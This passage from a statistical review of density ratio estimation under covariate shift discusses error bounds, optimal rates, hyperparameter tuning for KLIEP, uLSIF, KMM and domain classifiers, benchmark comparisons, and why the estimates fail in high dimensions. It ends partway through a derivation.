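For a neural network, the proof usually bounds the excess training objective first, meaning the gap between the expected objective at the fitted ratio and at the true one. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) gives a simple way to turn this into an error in the ratio. If the second derivative f″ of the Bregman function is at least μ over the range of possible ratios, then

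E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] ≤ (2/μ) · (excess objective).

For least squares, μ is 1 and the factor is 2 whatever the range of the ratios. If ratios can go up to 28.8, as in the Gaussian example, the factor is about 58 for KLIEP and about 1,700 for the logistic loss. The same excess objective therefore gives a much looser bound on the squared error under the losses that give large ratios little weight. If the ratio has no upper limit, μ is zero for KLIEP and the logistic loss, and the inequality gives no bound.

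Estimating log w avoids the need for an upper limit on the ratio. According to Liu and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this with deep networks, but their analysis requires the true ratio to stay above a positive constant, since otherwise log w has no lower limit. Other analyses cap the ratio and raise the cap as the sample grows. Earlier work of this kind assumed that the capped ratio was equally smooth everywhere, with a smoothness index that changed with the sample size. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) instead requires smoothness only on each bounded region and allows it to deteriorate further out.

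These theorems concern networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. The networks in the proofs differ greatly from those used in practice. For a ratio of smoothness 2.5 in ten dimensions, the smallest network in Xu, Yu and Huang's construction has about 590 layers, each about a million units wide. The construction proves that a suitable network exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The results are therefore little guide to how a network of ordinary size will perform.

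### The best possible rate

Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, settle how fast any method can estimate the ratio at a single point x, given only that the ratio is smooth near x. If it has smoothness s in d dimensions, the best possible mean squared error shrinks like

n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where n is the size of the smaller sample. The training density must also be above a positive constant on a fixed share of every small ball around x, and neither density may be unbounded there. The densities need not be smooth. Holzmann and Meister show that their conditions even allow cases in which no method could estimate the two densities consistently across the whole class. This is strong support for the argument that the ratio can be easier to estimate than the densities.

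Direct estimation is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. With s = 2, the rate is n^(−4/(4+d)), the same as for kernel density estimation. KLIEP's rate, n^(−1/(2+γ)) with γ = d/s, is the same once squared. A faster rate requires stronger assumptions, such as that the ratio is a mixture of Gaussian kernels or depends on few variables.

The local polynomial estimator fits a polynomial to the ratio near x by minimising the least-squares objective, with nearby points weighted most heavily. A polynomial of degree zero gives the ratio of two kernel density estimates with the same width. This already achieves the best rate for ratios with smoothness up to 1. Dividing two density estimates can therefore work if both use the same width, because much of the smoothing then affects the numerator and denominator alike.

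To show what the higher degrees add, the table gives the estimate at the peak in the Gaussian example, with unlimited data and Gaussian smoothing of width 0.2.

| Method | Estimated ratio at x = 7/3 |
|---|---|
| Exact q divided by smoothed p | 19 |
| Smoothed q divided by smoothed p | 21 |
| Local straight line | 27 |
| True ratio | 28.8 |

Using the same width for both densities helps only a little here, because most of the nearby training points lie to the left of the peak, where the ratio is lower. The straight line corrects for this slope. Holzmann and Meister also prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and give a variance estimate, which can be used to build confidence intervals for the ratio at a point.

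Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, prove an optimal rate for a related problem where the distribution of the output changes but the distribution of the input given the output stays the same. The weight then depends on the output, which is unknown in deployment, so their result does not apply to covariate shift.

### Testing the assumptions on the Gaussian example

In the Gaussian example, the ratio is a bump that peaks at 28.8 and falls to zero on both sides. Exchanging the two distributions, so that training inputs follow N(2, 0.25²) and deployment inputs N(1, 0.5²), gives the reciprocal,

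w(x) = (1/28.8) · exp(6(x − 7/3)²),

which never drops below 0.035 and grows without limit. The table compares the main condition of each theorem with both cases on the whole line.

| Method | Main condition | Original | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | Ratio between two positive constants | No | No |
| KuLSIF | Ratio in the RKHS | Yes, if the kernel width is below 0.41 | No |
| KMM | Ratio at most B | Yes, B = 28.8 | No |
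| Logistic regression | Log ratio linear in the features | Yes, with x and x² | Yes, with x and x² |
| Network for log w | Ratio above a positive constant | No | Yes |
| Capped relative ratio | Finite moment of order above 4 | Yes | No |
| Local polynomial | Smooth ratio and enough training density near x | Yes | Yes |

The ratio of two Gaussians can satisfy the condition for KuLSIF, although Kanamori and colleagues remark that it violates the condition if the means or variances differ. Their remark holds when the deployment distribution is at least as wide as the training distribution, because the ratio is then unbounded. Here the deployment distribution is narrower, and the ratio is a multiple of a Gaussian kernel of width 0.29. It lies in the RKHS of every Gaussian kernel narrower than 0.41, but not in that of a kernel of width 0.8.

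In the exchanged case, E_p[w^m] is finite only for m below 4/3. E_p[w²] is therefore infinite, so a weighted average generally has infinite variance, even if the analyst knows the ratio exactly. For one-dimensional Gaussians, E_p[w²] is finite only if the deployment variance is less than twice the training variance, and E_p[w⁴] is finite only if it is less than 4/3 times the training variance.

Most of the theorems also assume a bounded input space. Restricting the inputs to [0, 3] bounds the ratio above and away from zero, so the KLIEP condition holds in both cases. But the ratio's lower limit is about 2·10^(−13) in the original case, and its upper limit is about 5·10^12 in the exchanged case. Error bounds whose constants depend on such limits are useless at any realistic sample size. The constants also tend to grow with the distance between the distributions. For one family of losses, *Bounds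 on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error that is exponential in the KL divergence, which matters most in high dimensions.

Estimating the ratio is also hard in the exchanged case, despite the conditions that hold there. Logistic regression with x and x² has the right form, and the local polynomial converges at every fixed point. But half of the deployment inputs lie below x = 1, where the ratio exceeds 1,400, and a sample of 200 training inputs has less than a 1% chance of containing any in that region.

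## Choosing hyperparameters, and how the tuned methods compare

Each of these estimators has settings, such as a kernel width or a penalty, that its objective does not determine. The convergence theorems give rates at which a penalty should shrink as the sample grows, but not the value to use for a sample of 200. These settings can greatly affect the estimate. In the Gaussian example, too wide a kernel reduced KLIEP's estimate at the peak from 28.8 to 4.7.

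### Why the final model cannot choose the weights

Ordinary validation error estimates loss on the training distribution, not the deployment distribution, so it is an unreliable way to compare final models trained with the weights from different hyperparameter settings. Weighting the validation error corrects this only if the weights are already right. If each setting is scored with its own weights, a setting can score well by giving little weight to the examples where the model's error is high.

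In the three-category example, the true ratios give an estimated loss of 0.38, uniform weights give 0.18, and weights that put everything on category A give 0.10. Minimizing the weighted validation error would select the category A weights, although A makes up only a fifth of deployment.

Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to choose the settings of the ratio estimator first, using only the unlabelled inputs. Once the weights are fixed, the analyst can use weighted cross-validation to choose the settings of the final model. Labelled deployment examples could also be used to choose the settings, but an analyst who has many of them hardly needs the weights.

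### KLIEP: held-out deployment points

KLIEP maximises the average log ratio over deployment inputs, so the same average on held-out inputs can serve as its score. The procedure for each candidate width is:

1. Split the deployment sample into, say, five parts.
2. Fit ŵ on four parts, using the whole training sample for the normalisation.
3. Average log ŵ over the fifth part.
4. Repeat for each part and average the five results.

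The analyst keeps the width with the highest average held-out score. A higher score means a smaller KL divergence, so the 2008 paper's instruction to choose the model that "minimizes" the score is a slip. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, Sugiyama and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times and found that the held-out score followed the true score closely across widths.

They point out that only the deployment sample is split, so the procedure still works when there are few training inputs but many deployment inputs. However, every fold uses the same training points to normalise the fit, so the score cannot reveal a ratio that is too high because the training sample happens to contain few inputs of some kind.

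If 20 training inputs are split 13, 6 and 1 between A, B and C, where two C inputs were expected, KLIEP with one function per category estimates a ratio of 10 for C. With a large deployment sample, its held-out score is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.59 for the true ratios with exact averages. Subtracting the log of the average of ŵ over fresh training inputs would correct the inflated score. With exact averages, this gives 0.52, which is below the score of the true ratios.

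Sugiyama and colleagues also note that choosing a width by held-out likelihood can be inconsistent in ordinary density estimation, and they leave open whether the same can happen with density ratios.

### Least squares: leaving out one pair at a time

LSIF and uLSIF choose the hyperparameters with the lowest held-out value of their objective J, which is half the average of ŵ² over held-out training inputs minus the average of ŵ over held-out deployment inputs. They hold out part of each sample, so the score can expose a ratio that is too high on the training inputs. In the example with 20 inputs, the ratio of 10 for C gives J = −0.18 with exact averages, which is worse than the −0.5 from uniform weights.

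For uLSIF, Kanamori and colleagues derive an exact leave-one-out score. It removes one training input x_i and one deployment input x'_i at the same time, refits, and evaluates J on the removed pair. Averaged over n pairs, where n is the size of the smaller sample, the score is

(1/n) Σ_i [½ŵ_i(x_i)² − ŵ_i(x'_i)],

where ŵ_i is the ratio fitted without pair i. The refitting takes almost no extra work. Let φ_i be the vector of function values at x_i. Removing x_i changes the matrix in uLSIF's linear equations, up to a constant factor, from

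A = n_tr H + (n_tr − 1)λI to A − φ_iφ_i'.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

(A − φ_iφ_i')⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹φ_iφ_i'A⁻¹/(1 − φ_i'A⁻¹φ_i).

A is the same for every pair, so each combination of width and penalty needs only one inversion. With 200 pairs and nine candidate values each for the width and penalty, this takes 81 inversions of a 100 × 100 matrix instead of 16,200.

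*Constructive Setting of the Density Ratio Estimation Problem and its Rigorous Solution* (2013) reports that uLSIF performed better with five-fold cross-validation than with its default, the leave-one-out shortcut. This may be because, with 100 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, leave-one-out scores the fit on only 100 of the deployment inputs.

More generally, J squares the ratio, so a few training points can dominate it. For the true ratio in the Gaussian example, with 200 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, J averages −7.4 with a standard error of about 3. KLIEP's score averages about 2.3 with a standard error of about 0.27, most of which comes from the normalisation. Comparing candidates on the same points cancels much of this noise, but large ratios still make least-squares tuning less reliable.

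Kanamori and colleagues also give an information criterion for LSIF. It adds a correction for the number of active coefficients to the value of J on the fitting data. The criterion avoids refitting, but it is accurate only in large samples, so they prefer cross-validation.

Yamada and colleagues also use cross-validation to choose the kernel width and the penalty for the relative ratio. They cannot use the score to choose the mixing proportion α, because each α defines a different target. In the three-category example, the lowest possible value of the objective is −1.43 at α = 0 and −0.62 at α = 0.5, so choosing the lower value would favour α = 0 however unstable its weights were.

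### Domain classifiers: held-out log loss

For a domain classifier, the score is the log loss on held-out inputs from both samples. Any standard classification package computes it, and it works for every kind of classifier. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* shows a typical procedure for boosted trees and neural networks. Training stops when the validation loss has not improved for ten trees or five passes through the data, with a limit of 1,000 trees or passes. The procedure trains a model this way for each combination of settings and keeps the model with the lowest validation loss.

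Errors in large ratios change the log loss only slightly. In the earlier example, when a classifier gives category C a weight of 9 instead of 5, the expected log loss rises from 0.568 to 0.574. The estimated deployment loss, after rescaling, rises from 0.38 to 0.44. The difference in log loss would reach two standard errors with about 1,500 held-out inputs. If several classifiers have nearly the same log loss, it is therefore worth comparing their weights as well.

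The analyst can also use a held-out score to compare methods. The fitting objectives of KLIEP, uLSIF and a classifier are not comparable with one another, but all three methods return a function, so the analyst can evaluate J for each on the same held-out inputs.

### Kernel mean matching: conventions instead of a score

The original KMM gives weights only at its training points, so it cannot be scored on held-out data. Its objective cannot be used to choose the kernel width either, because each width defines a different distance between distributions. A very wide kernel makes all inputs look alike, so the distance is close to zero whatever the weights are. Minimising it over the width would select the widest kernel.

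The usual convention is to set the width to the median distance between inputs, so half of all pairs have a similarity above exp(−½), or 0.61. Kanamori and colleagues call this heuristic popular but see no strong justification for it. A sensible width depends on how quickly the ratio changes, which the median distance does not measure. For example, adding irrelevant features increases the median distance without changing the ratio.

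For the other two settings, the benchmark papers reuse Huang and colleagues' cap of B = 1000 and slack of ε = (√n_tr − 1)/√n_tr. With these values, the cap again has no effect. With 100 training points, the average weight can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. As the sample grows, ε approaches 1, although the theory behind the constraint suggests it should shrink like B/√n_tr.

Que and Belkin, in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem*, proposed a more general score in 2013, cross-density cross-validation. It uses the fact that weighting should equalise the averages of any function in the two samples. For F test functions u_1, …, u_F, the score is

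(1/F) Σ_l [average of ŵ(x)u_l(x) over held-out training inputs − average of u_l(x) over held-out deployment inputs]².

The test functions need not form a good basis for representing the ratio. Que and Belkin use random linear functions, or indicators of random half-spaces, which equal 1 on one side of a boundary through the origin and 0 on the other. They use five-fold cross-validation to search ten kernel widths, starting from the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours and doubling each time.

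The choice of test functions limits what the score can detect. Linear functions only compare means, so the wrong weights exp(4x − 6) from the Gaussian example would pass. Functions that split the inputs at a boundary through the origin would also detect little in that example, because in one dimension the boundary is the point x = 0 and nearly all the inputs lie above it. Centring the data and drawing boundaries at random positions would help. The score also requires ŵ at held-out inputs, so it applies to KMM only in the versions that fit a function. Que and Belkin left KMM out of one comparison for this reason.

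### Defaults in a current package

Most users will rely on a package's defaults. Volker (2026), in *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation*, documents version 0.2.3 of the R package densityratio, which implements KLIEP, uLSIF, KMM and several other estimators.

| Setting | kliep() | ulsif() | kmm() |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate kernel widths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Range, as quantiles of the distances between inputs | 25% to 75% | 5% to 95% | 25% to 75% |
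| Maximum number of kernels | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Other candidates | Step sizes from 10 down to 0.00001 | 20 penalties from 0.001 to 1,000 | None |
| Cross-validation | Five-fold | No setting for the number of folds | Five-fold |

The search runs automatically when the user leaves the settings blank. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) notes that the user can also give ulsif() a list of candidates to choose from.

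Despite its name, kmm() differs from the program of Huang and colleagues. It fits a function with up to 200 kernels, which makes cross-validation possible, and by default it imposes no constraints. Results from one method are therefore weak evidence about the other.

By default, all three functions first standardise each variable by its mean and standard deviation in the deployment sample. Because one width applies to every variable, a variable measured in dollars would otherwise dominate one measured in years. Standardisation also affects which widths are sensible. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* searches widths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for both KLIEP and uLSIF. None of these is close to the 0.29 that suits the Gaussian example, but dividing the inputs by the deployment standard deviation of 0.25 turns 0.29 into about 1.2. If the search selects the smallest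 or largest candidate, the analyst should extend the range and search again.

### Checking the fitted weights

A good held-out score only means that a setting is better than the other candidates. The fitted ratio can also be checked against some properties of the true ratio, preferably on data not used in the fit.

The weights should average about 1 over the training distribution. KLIEP forces this on the sample it was fitted to, so checking its average is informative only on training inputs it was not fitted to. How far the average can stray from 1 by chance depends on the shift. With 200 inputs and the true ratio, its standard error is 0.10 in the three-category example and 0.26 in the Gaussian one, so an average of 0.7 would be suspicious only in the three-category example. With uLSIF, a low average usually results from the penalty.

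The weighted training averages of the features should also match their deployment averages. Log-linear KLIEP matches the features in its model by construction, so the analyst should check squares, products or variables left out of the model. Some imbalance is normal even with the true weights. In the Gaussian example with 200 training inputs, the weighted mean of x under those weights has a standard error of about 0.065, a quarter of the deployment standard deviation.

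The effective sample size shows how much data remains after weighting, but it can look healthy when the training sample has missed part of the deployment distribution. The identity that justifies weighting gives an additional check, because

E_p[w(x)²] = E_q[w(x)].

Both sides are 14.9 in the Gaussian example. In the earlier case where all 200 training inputs fell below x = 2 and the effective sample size did not reveal the problem, the average of w² over those inputs would be about 3.4, while the average of w over the deployment inputs would still be about 14.9. The check is less reliable with an estimated ratio, since ŵ may also be wrong where there are no training inputs. Without a penalty or truncation, uLSIF makes the two sides equal on the data it was fitted to, so this check also needs held-out inputs.

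Counting the zero weights is also useful, because Loog found that uLSIF regularly set so many to zero that too few training points remained to estimate the final classifier's covariance matrices.

Finally, if the two samples come from the same distribution, weighting only adds noise. The summary functions in Volker's package include an optional permutation test for a difference, which uses 100 permutations and which the user has to switch on. A significant result indicates that the distributions differ, but not that the estimated ratio is accurate. None of these checks can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

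### The first benchmark: recovering a known ratio

Sugiyama and colleagues compared KLIEP with KMM, logistic regression and separate density estimates on data where they knew the true ratio. The training inputs came from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the deployment inputs came from the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by 1 in the first coordinate, x_1. The true ratio is therefore exp(x_1 − ½), which doesn't depend on the other coordinates. Every test used 1,000 deployment inputs. One series used 100 training inputs and varied d from 1 to 20, while another kept d at 10 and increased the training sample from 50 to 150.

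The error from estimating the two densities separately rose sharply with dimension. The performance of KLIEP, KMM and logistic regression depended on the kernel width. Among the three methods tuned by cross-validation, KLIEP was significantly more accurate than logistic regression and separate density estimation.

The comparison put logistic regression at a disadvantage. The model had a Gaussian kernel centered on every training and deployment input and, as Kanamori and colleagues later noted, no penalty, so it could separate the two samples completely. Logistic regression on the raw coordinates would have had exactly the right form, but the comparison did not include it. When Kanamori and colleagues repeated the test with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, logistic regression was the most accurate of the existing methods, and uLSIF was comparable. KMM did poorly with the median width.

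Both papers describe the errors as falling with sample size, but part of that fall comes from the error measure. It rescales both the true and the estimated weights to sum to 1, then averages the squared differences. Each rescaled weight is about 1/n_tr, so the error shrinks as the training sample grows even if the estimates do not improve. Uniform weights, which use no information about the shift, would have an error of about 0.00017 with 100 training inputs, and their error would fall by a factor of nine between 50 and 150 inputs. Neither paper includes uniform weights in this test.

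### The second benchmark: nine datasets

The next test measured the error of a final model trained with the weights, which is what matters in practice. It used five regression and four classification datasets with 7 to 21 features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In each run, Sugiyama and colleagues picked one feature at random and built a deployment sample of 500 by accepting each candidate with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is its value of that feature. They took the 100 training examples from the remaining data without any selection. The final model was a regularised least-squares fit with only 50 Gaussian kernels, so that it would be misspecified. They chose its settings by weighted cross-validation.

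This shift is mild, so large gains were unlikely. If the chosen feature were spread evenly between 0 and 1, no ratio would exceed 1.5, and the 100 training examples would have an effective sample size of about 74.

Relative to the error without weighting, the average error over the nine datasets and 100 runs was 0.95 with KLIEP and 1.07 with both separate densities and logistic regression. For KMM it was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.20 with kernel widths of 0.01, 0.3 and 1, three of the ten widths that Sugiyama and colleagues tried. In practice, nobody could have picked the best width without deployment labels. At a width of 0.01, almost every pair of inputs has a similarity near zero, so all the weights come out nearly equal, and the 1.00 is effectively the error without weighting.

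Kanamori and colleagues repeated the test in 2009 with uLSIF, KMM using the median width, and logistic regression with a penalty. The table gives their results, again relative to the error without weighting.

| Dataset | Separate densities | KMM, median width | Logistic regression | KLIEP | uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fh | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| kin-8fm | 1.12 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
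| kin-8nh | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| kin-8nm | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| abalone | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| image | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ringnorm | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| twonorm | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| waveform | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Average | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Running time | 0.82 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

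The two papers are not independent tests. Their figures for separate densities are identical, and their figures for KLIEP differ on only one dataset. Masashi Sugiyama co-wrote both papers, and in each the newly proposed method is the best or close to it.

The averages, and therefore the ranking, depend heavily on the first four datasets, which are versions of the same robot-arm simulation. On those four, logistic regression averages 1.23 and KMM 1.45, both worse than uniform weights. On the other five, logistic regression (0.95), KMM (0.96), KLIEP (0.94) and uLSIF (0.93) are nearly tied. Estimating the two densities separately averages 1.02 on those five and is the only method that doesn't improve on uniform weights.

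KMM probably failed there because the kernel was too wide. For eight inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the median distance between points is about 1.15, and in 2008 a width of 1 gave similarly bad results on the same four datasets. With a kernel this wide, very different weights produce almost the same kernel mean, and the cap and the slack did little to constrain the weights.

The spread between runs is much larger than the differences between methods. The standard deviation over the 100 runs averages 0.38 without weighting and 0.35 with KLIEP. If the runs are treated as unpaired, a gain of 0.05 is about one standard error of the difference on a single dataset and about three when averaged over nine datasets, so KLIEP's advantage over uniform weights is probably real. But in any one application with 100 training examples, the result depends far more on which examples happen to be drawn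 than on a gain of that size.

uLSIF ran fastest, though the running times depend on the software. On the Gaussian data, logistic regression took about five times as long as uLSIF to search nine widths and nine penalties. In a separate test on outlier detection, which Kanamori and colleagues ran in R instead of MATLAB, KLIEP took 11.7 times as long as uLSIF, and KMM took 751 times as long. For samples this small, an analyst who fits the ratio once will barely notice the difference between uLSIF, KLIEP and logistic regression.

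### Comparisons by other groups

Loog tested KLIEP and uLSIF with the original software. He proposed a rival method, but had no stake in how the existing methods ranked against each other. For the training data, he kept only about a fifth of the points in two opposite quadrants of the first two principal components. If the quadrants held equal shares of the data, the true ratio would be 3 in the thinned quadrants and 0.6 elsewhere, a stronger shift than in the nine-dataset benchmark.

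KLIEP returned no usable weights on four of the 14 datasets because its optimisation went wrong. uLSIF failed on four datasets when the training sets were small and on one when they were larger. With linear discriminant analysis as the final classifier and the larger training sets, KLIEP had a lower error than separate density estimates on seven of the ten datasets where it worked. The separate estimates beat uLSIF on eight of the 13 where uLSIF worked. Separate estimates did much better here than in the earlier benchmarks. One likely reason is that Loog had first reduced the dimension, so that nine of the 14 datasets had six inputs or fewer.

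Que and Belkin also compared the existing methods with their own method, FIRE. On the CPUsmall regression dataset, they shifted the inputs along the first principal component and fitted a linear model by weighted least squares. The table shows the normalised squared error, using the lower value where the result depended on the test functions used for tuning.

| Weights | 100 labelled examples | 200 | 500 |
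|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Separate densities, with a floor on the denominator | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| KMM | 1.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| LSIF | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| FIRE, best version | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Here weighting cut the error by more than a third in every column with every method except KMM, which at least doubled it. Estimating the densities separately did slightly better than LSIF, which suggests that tiny denominators cause much of the trouble with separate estimation and that a simple floor can remove it. On a second dataset, another version of the robot-arm simulation, the unweighted error with 100 labelled examples was 0.59, and every method had an error between 0.56 and 0.58. Whether weighting helped depended far more on the dataset than on the choice between LSIF, FIRE and separate densities.

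The most independent evidence comes from *SKADA-Bench* (2024), which compares many methods for adapting a model to new data, including KLIEP and KMM. It chose their hyperparameters by circular validation, which avoids the circularity described earlier. In this procedure, the adapted model labels the deployment inputs, a second model learns from those labels, and the score is the second model's accuracy on the original training labels.

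On data with a simulated covariate shift, accuracy was 0.88 without weighting, 0.88 with KLIEP and 0.89 with KMM. When the base model was a linear classifier, reweighting significantly improved on no weighting, as expected if weights mainly help misspecified models. Weighting helped little on real datasets. On phishing websites, accuracy was 0.91 with either method and without weighting. On mushrooms, it was 0.72 without weighting, 0.72 with KLIEP and 0.74 with KMM, and on brain-computer recordings it was 0.55, 0.55 and 0.52 respectively. *SKADA-Bench* suggests that a lack of overlap may explain such results, particularly on its image datasets. The relation between inputs and labels may also have changed in the real data, and no choice of kernel width or penalty can correct for that.

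## Why ratio estimates fail in high dimensions

When inputs have hundreds of dimensions, the true weights may be so uneven that even the exact density ratio is of little use, or the ratio may be usable but the estimate of it wrong. Enabe and Provasi, in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted average into bias from errors in the estimated ratio and random fluctuation that grows as the weights become more uneven. A better estimator reduces the bias but doesn't make the true weights more even.

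### When the true weights are too uneven

Suppose the inputs have 768 coordinates, a common length for text embeddings. Training inputs follow a Gaussian with mean zero and unit covariance. Deployment inputs follow the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by δ in every coordinate. Then

log w(x) = δ Σ_k x_k − 384δ²,
KL divergence from q to p = 768δ²/2,
E_p[w²] = exp(768δ²).

With δ = 0.1, E_p[w²] for a single coordinate is exp(0.01), or about 1.01. The coordinates are independent, so the second moments of their ratios multiply, and for 768 coordinates the product is about 2,165. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth for sequences, where each time step contributes a factor.

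The last column of the table gives the typical share of deployment inputs that lie further along the direction of the shift than any of 10,000 training inputs.

| δ | KL divergence (nats) | E_p[w²] | Effective sample size of 10,000 points | Deployment inputs beyond all training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 6.8 | 1,470 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 2,165 | 5 | 15% |
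| 0.25 | 24 | 7·10²⁰ | far below 1 | 99.9% |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate would be hard to notice in any one of them, but it reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 examples to about five. To keep an effective sample size of 100, the shift per coordinate, δ, must stay below about 0.077 standard deviations.

The effective sample sizes in the table come from the large-sample formula n_tr/E_p[w²]. Computing the effective sample size from 10,000 actual weights at δ = 0.1 would usually give a higher figure, several dozen. It is higher because E_p[w²] depends mostly on training inputs about 5.5 standard deviations out in the direction of the shift, and a sample of 10,000 almost never contains one. The sample also misses 15% of the deployment distribution, so the higher figure is not reassuring.

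Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of points needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, even when the weights are exact. This threshold is approximate, to within a factor that depends on how much log w varies across deployment inputs. In the example, exp(KL) is 46 at δ = 0.1, where the threshold could be 16 times higher or lower, and 26 billion at δ = 0.25. With 10,000 points at δ = 0.25, the true weights usually average less than 0.01 instead of 1, and one point typically has most of the total weight.

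This estimate, based on the KL divergence, is never larger than the one from the second moment. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones, and that the gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily large. For example, when training and deployment are exchanged for the one-dimensional Gaussians, E_p[w²] is infinite, but the KL divergence is 8.8 nats, which corresponds to about 6,700 points. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) supports using the second moment, the more cautious measure, because a sample much larger than E_p[w²] guarantees accurate averages of every bounded function. At δ = 0.1, the KL estimate of 46 points is clearly too small, while the second-moment estimate of 2,165 allows for events that most samples never contain.

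The variance of the weighted average, estimated from the weights themselves, can be small even when the average is far off, so it is not a safe check. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance probably falls below it, however far apart the two distributions are. In their example, 100 coin flips come up heads 50% of the time in training and 70% in deployment, a divergence of 8.2 nats. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the weighted average was far off.

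They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and requiring that average to be below, say, 1%. At δ = 0.1 with 10,000 points, the largest weight's share is typically about 9%. This check can also fail if the sample misses a small region that holds much of the deployment distribution.

Clipping the weights or using a relative ratio makes the weights more even, but also moves the target back towards the training distribution.

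### Kernels: all distances become alike

The squared distance between two training inputs in the example averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of only 78, so almost every pair is about 39 apart. If the analyst sets the kernel width to the median distance, 90% of kernel values lie between 0.58 and 0.63, close to exp(−½) = 0.61.

At δ = 0.1, the shift adds 7.7 to the average squared distance between a training input and a deployment input. This lowers their average similarity by 0.0015, about a tenth of the variation in similarity between pairs. Changing the kernel width does not increase this fraction, because it rescales the shift's effect and the variation together. With a width of 5, the typical similarity of two different inputs is about 5·10⁻¹⁴, so each kernel covers little more than its own centre.

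The median width also simplifies the kernel. Expanding the squared distance gives

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x‖²/(2σ²)) · exp(−‖x'‖²/(2σ²)) · exp(x·x'/σ²).

The first two factors hardly vary, because all the inputs have nearly the same length. The exponent x·x'/σ² has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the third factor is almost exactly 1 + x·x'/σ². This is a rescaled version of the kernel 1 + xx' from the discussion of kernel mean matching, and that kernel compares only the means of the two samples.

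In principle a Gaussian kernel still determines the whole distribution, but the terms beyond the mean are so small that sampling noise hides them. The method then recovers only a roughly linear ratio. The best linear approximation to w is 1 + δ Σ_k x_k. At δ = 0.1 it is negative for 36% of training inputs, and at the most extreme of 10,000 training inputs it is about 12, while the true ratio is about 800.

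Kernel estimates can fail in far fewer dimensions, even when the true weights would leave a usable effective sample size. In *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 points from each of two Gaussians whose means differed by 1 in the first coordinate only. In any dimension, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats and the true weights give an effective sample size of 37% of the original. Giving every example a weight of 1 has a mean squared error of e − 1, or 1.72, under the training distribution. uLSIF did essentially no better, with an error of 2.38 in ten dimensions and between 1.68 and 1.79 in 20 to 100 dimensions.

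### Classifiers: the samples separate

Candès and Sur proved a threshold that implies that, with 768 features and no shift, a linear boundary almost always separates two equal samples of fewer than about 768 points each. The analogous calculation for two Gaussians with δ = 0.1 raises this limit to about 2,400 points each. At δ = 0.25, the ideal boundary misclassifies about five of 20,000 pooled points, and logistic regression has enough free coefficients to classify those correctly too.

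The estimated weights can still be inaccurate when there is more data than the threshold needed to prevent separation. With d features and n pooled points, the usual large-sample formula for two nearly identical Gaussians gives the estimated log ratio a variance of about 4d/n at a new input. With 800 features and 10,000 points from each distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.4, so the estimated weights typically vary by around 40% even if the true ratio is 1 everywhere.

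In this example the analyst could avoid the problem by using the sum of the coordinates as the only feature. Logistic regression would then estimate the ratio well at δ = 0.1, but the weights would be as uneven as before.

### Neural networks: driving the loss down at single points

In high dimensions, hardly any deployment inputs have a training input nearby. A flexible network can therefore raise ŵ at the deployment points while keeping it near zero at the training points, which lowers the least-squares objective without limit. Kato and Teshima call this "train-loss hacking".

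Without its normalisation constraint, the KLIEP objective has the same weakness, because log ŵ can grow without bound. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but it approaches zero as ŵ goes to infinity at the deployment points and to zero at the training points. Capping the network's output at B helps little, because the network can still output B at every deployment point and zero at every training point.

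Kato and Teshima's correction starts from an assumed upper bound on the true ratio. If C is smaller than 1 divided by this bound, then p(x) − Cq(x) is never negative. They split the least-squares objective into two parts:

½E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] = ½(E_p[ŵ²] − C·E_q[ŵ²]) + E_q[½Cŵ² − ŵ].

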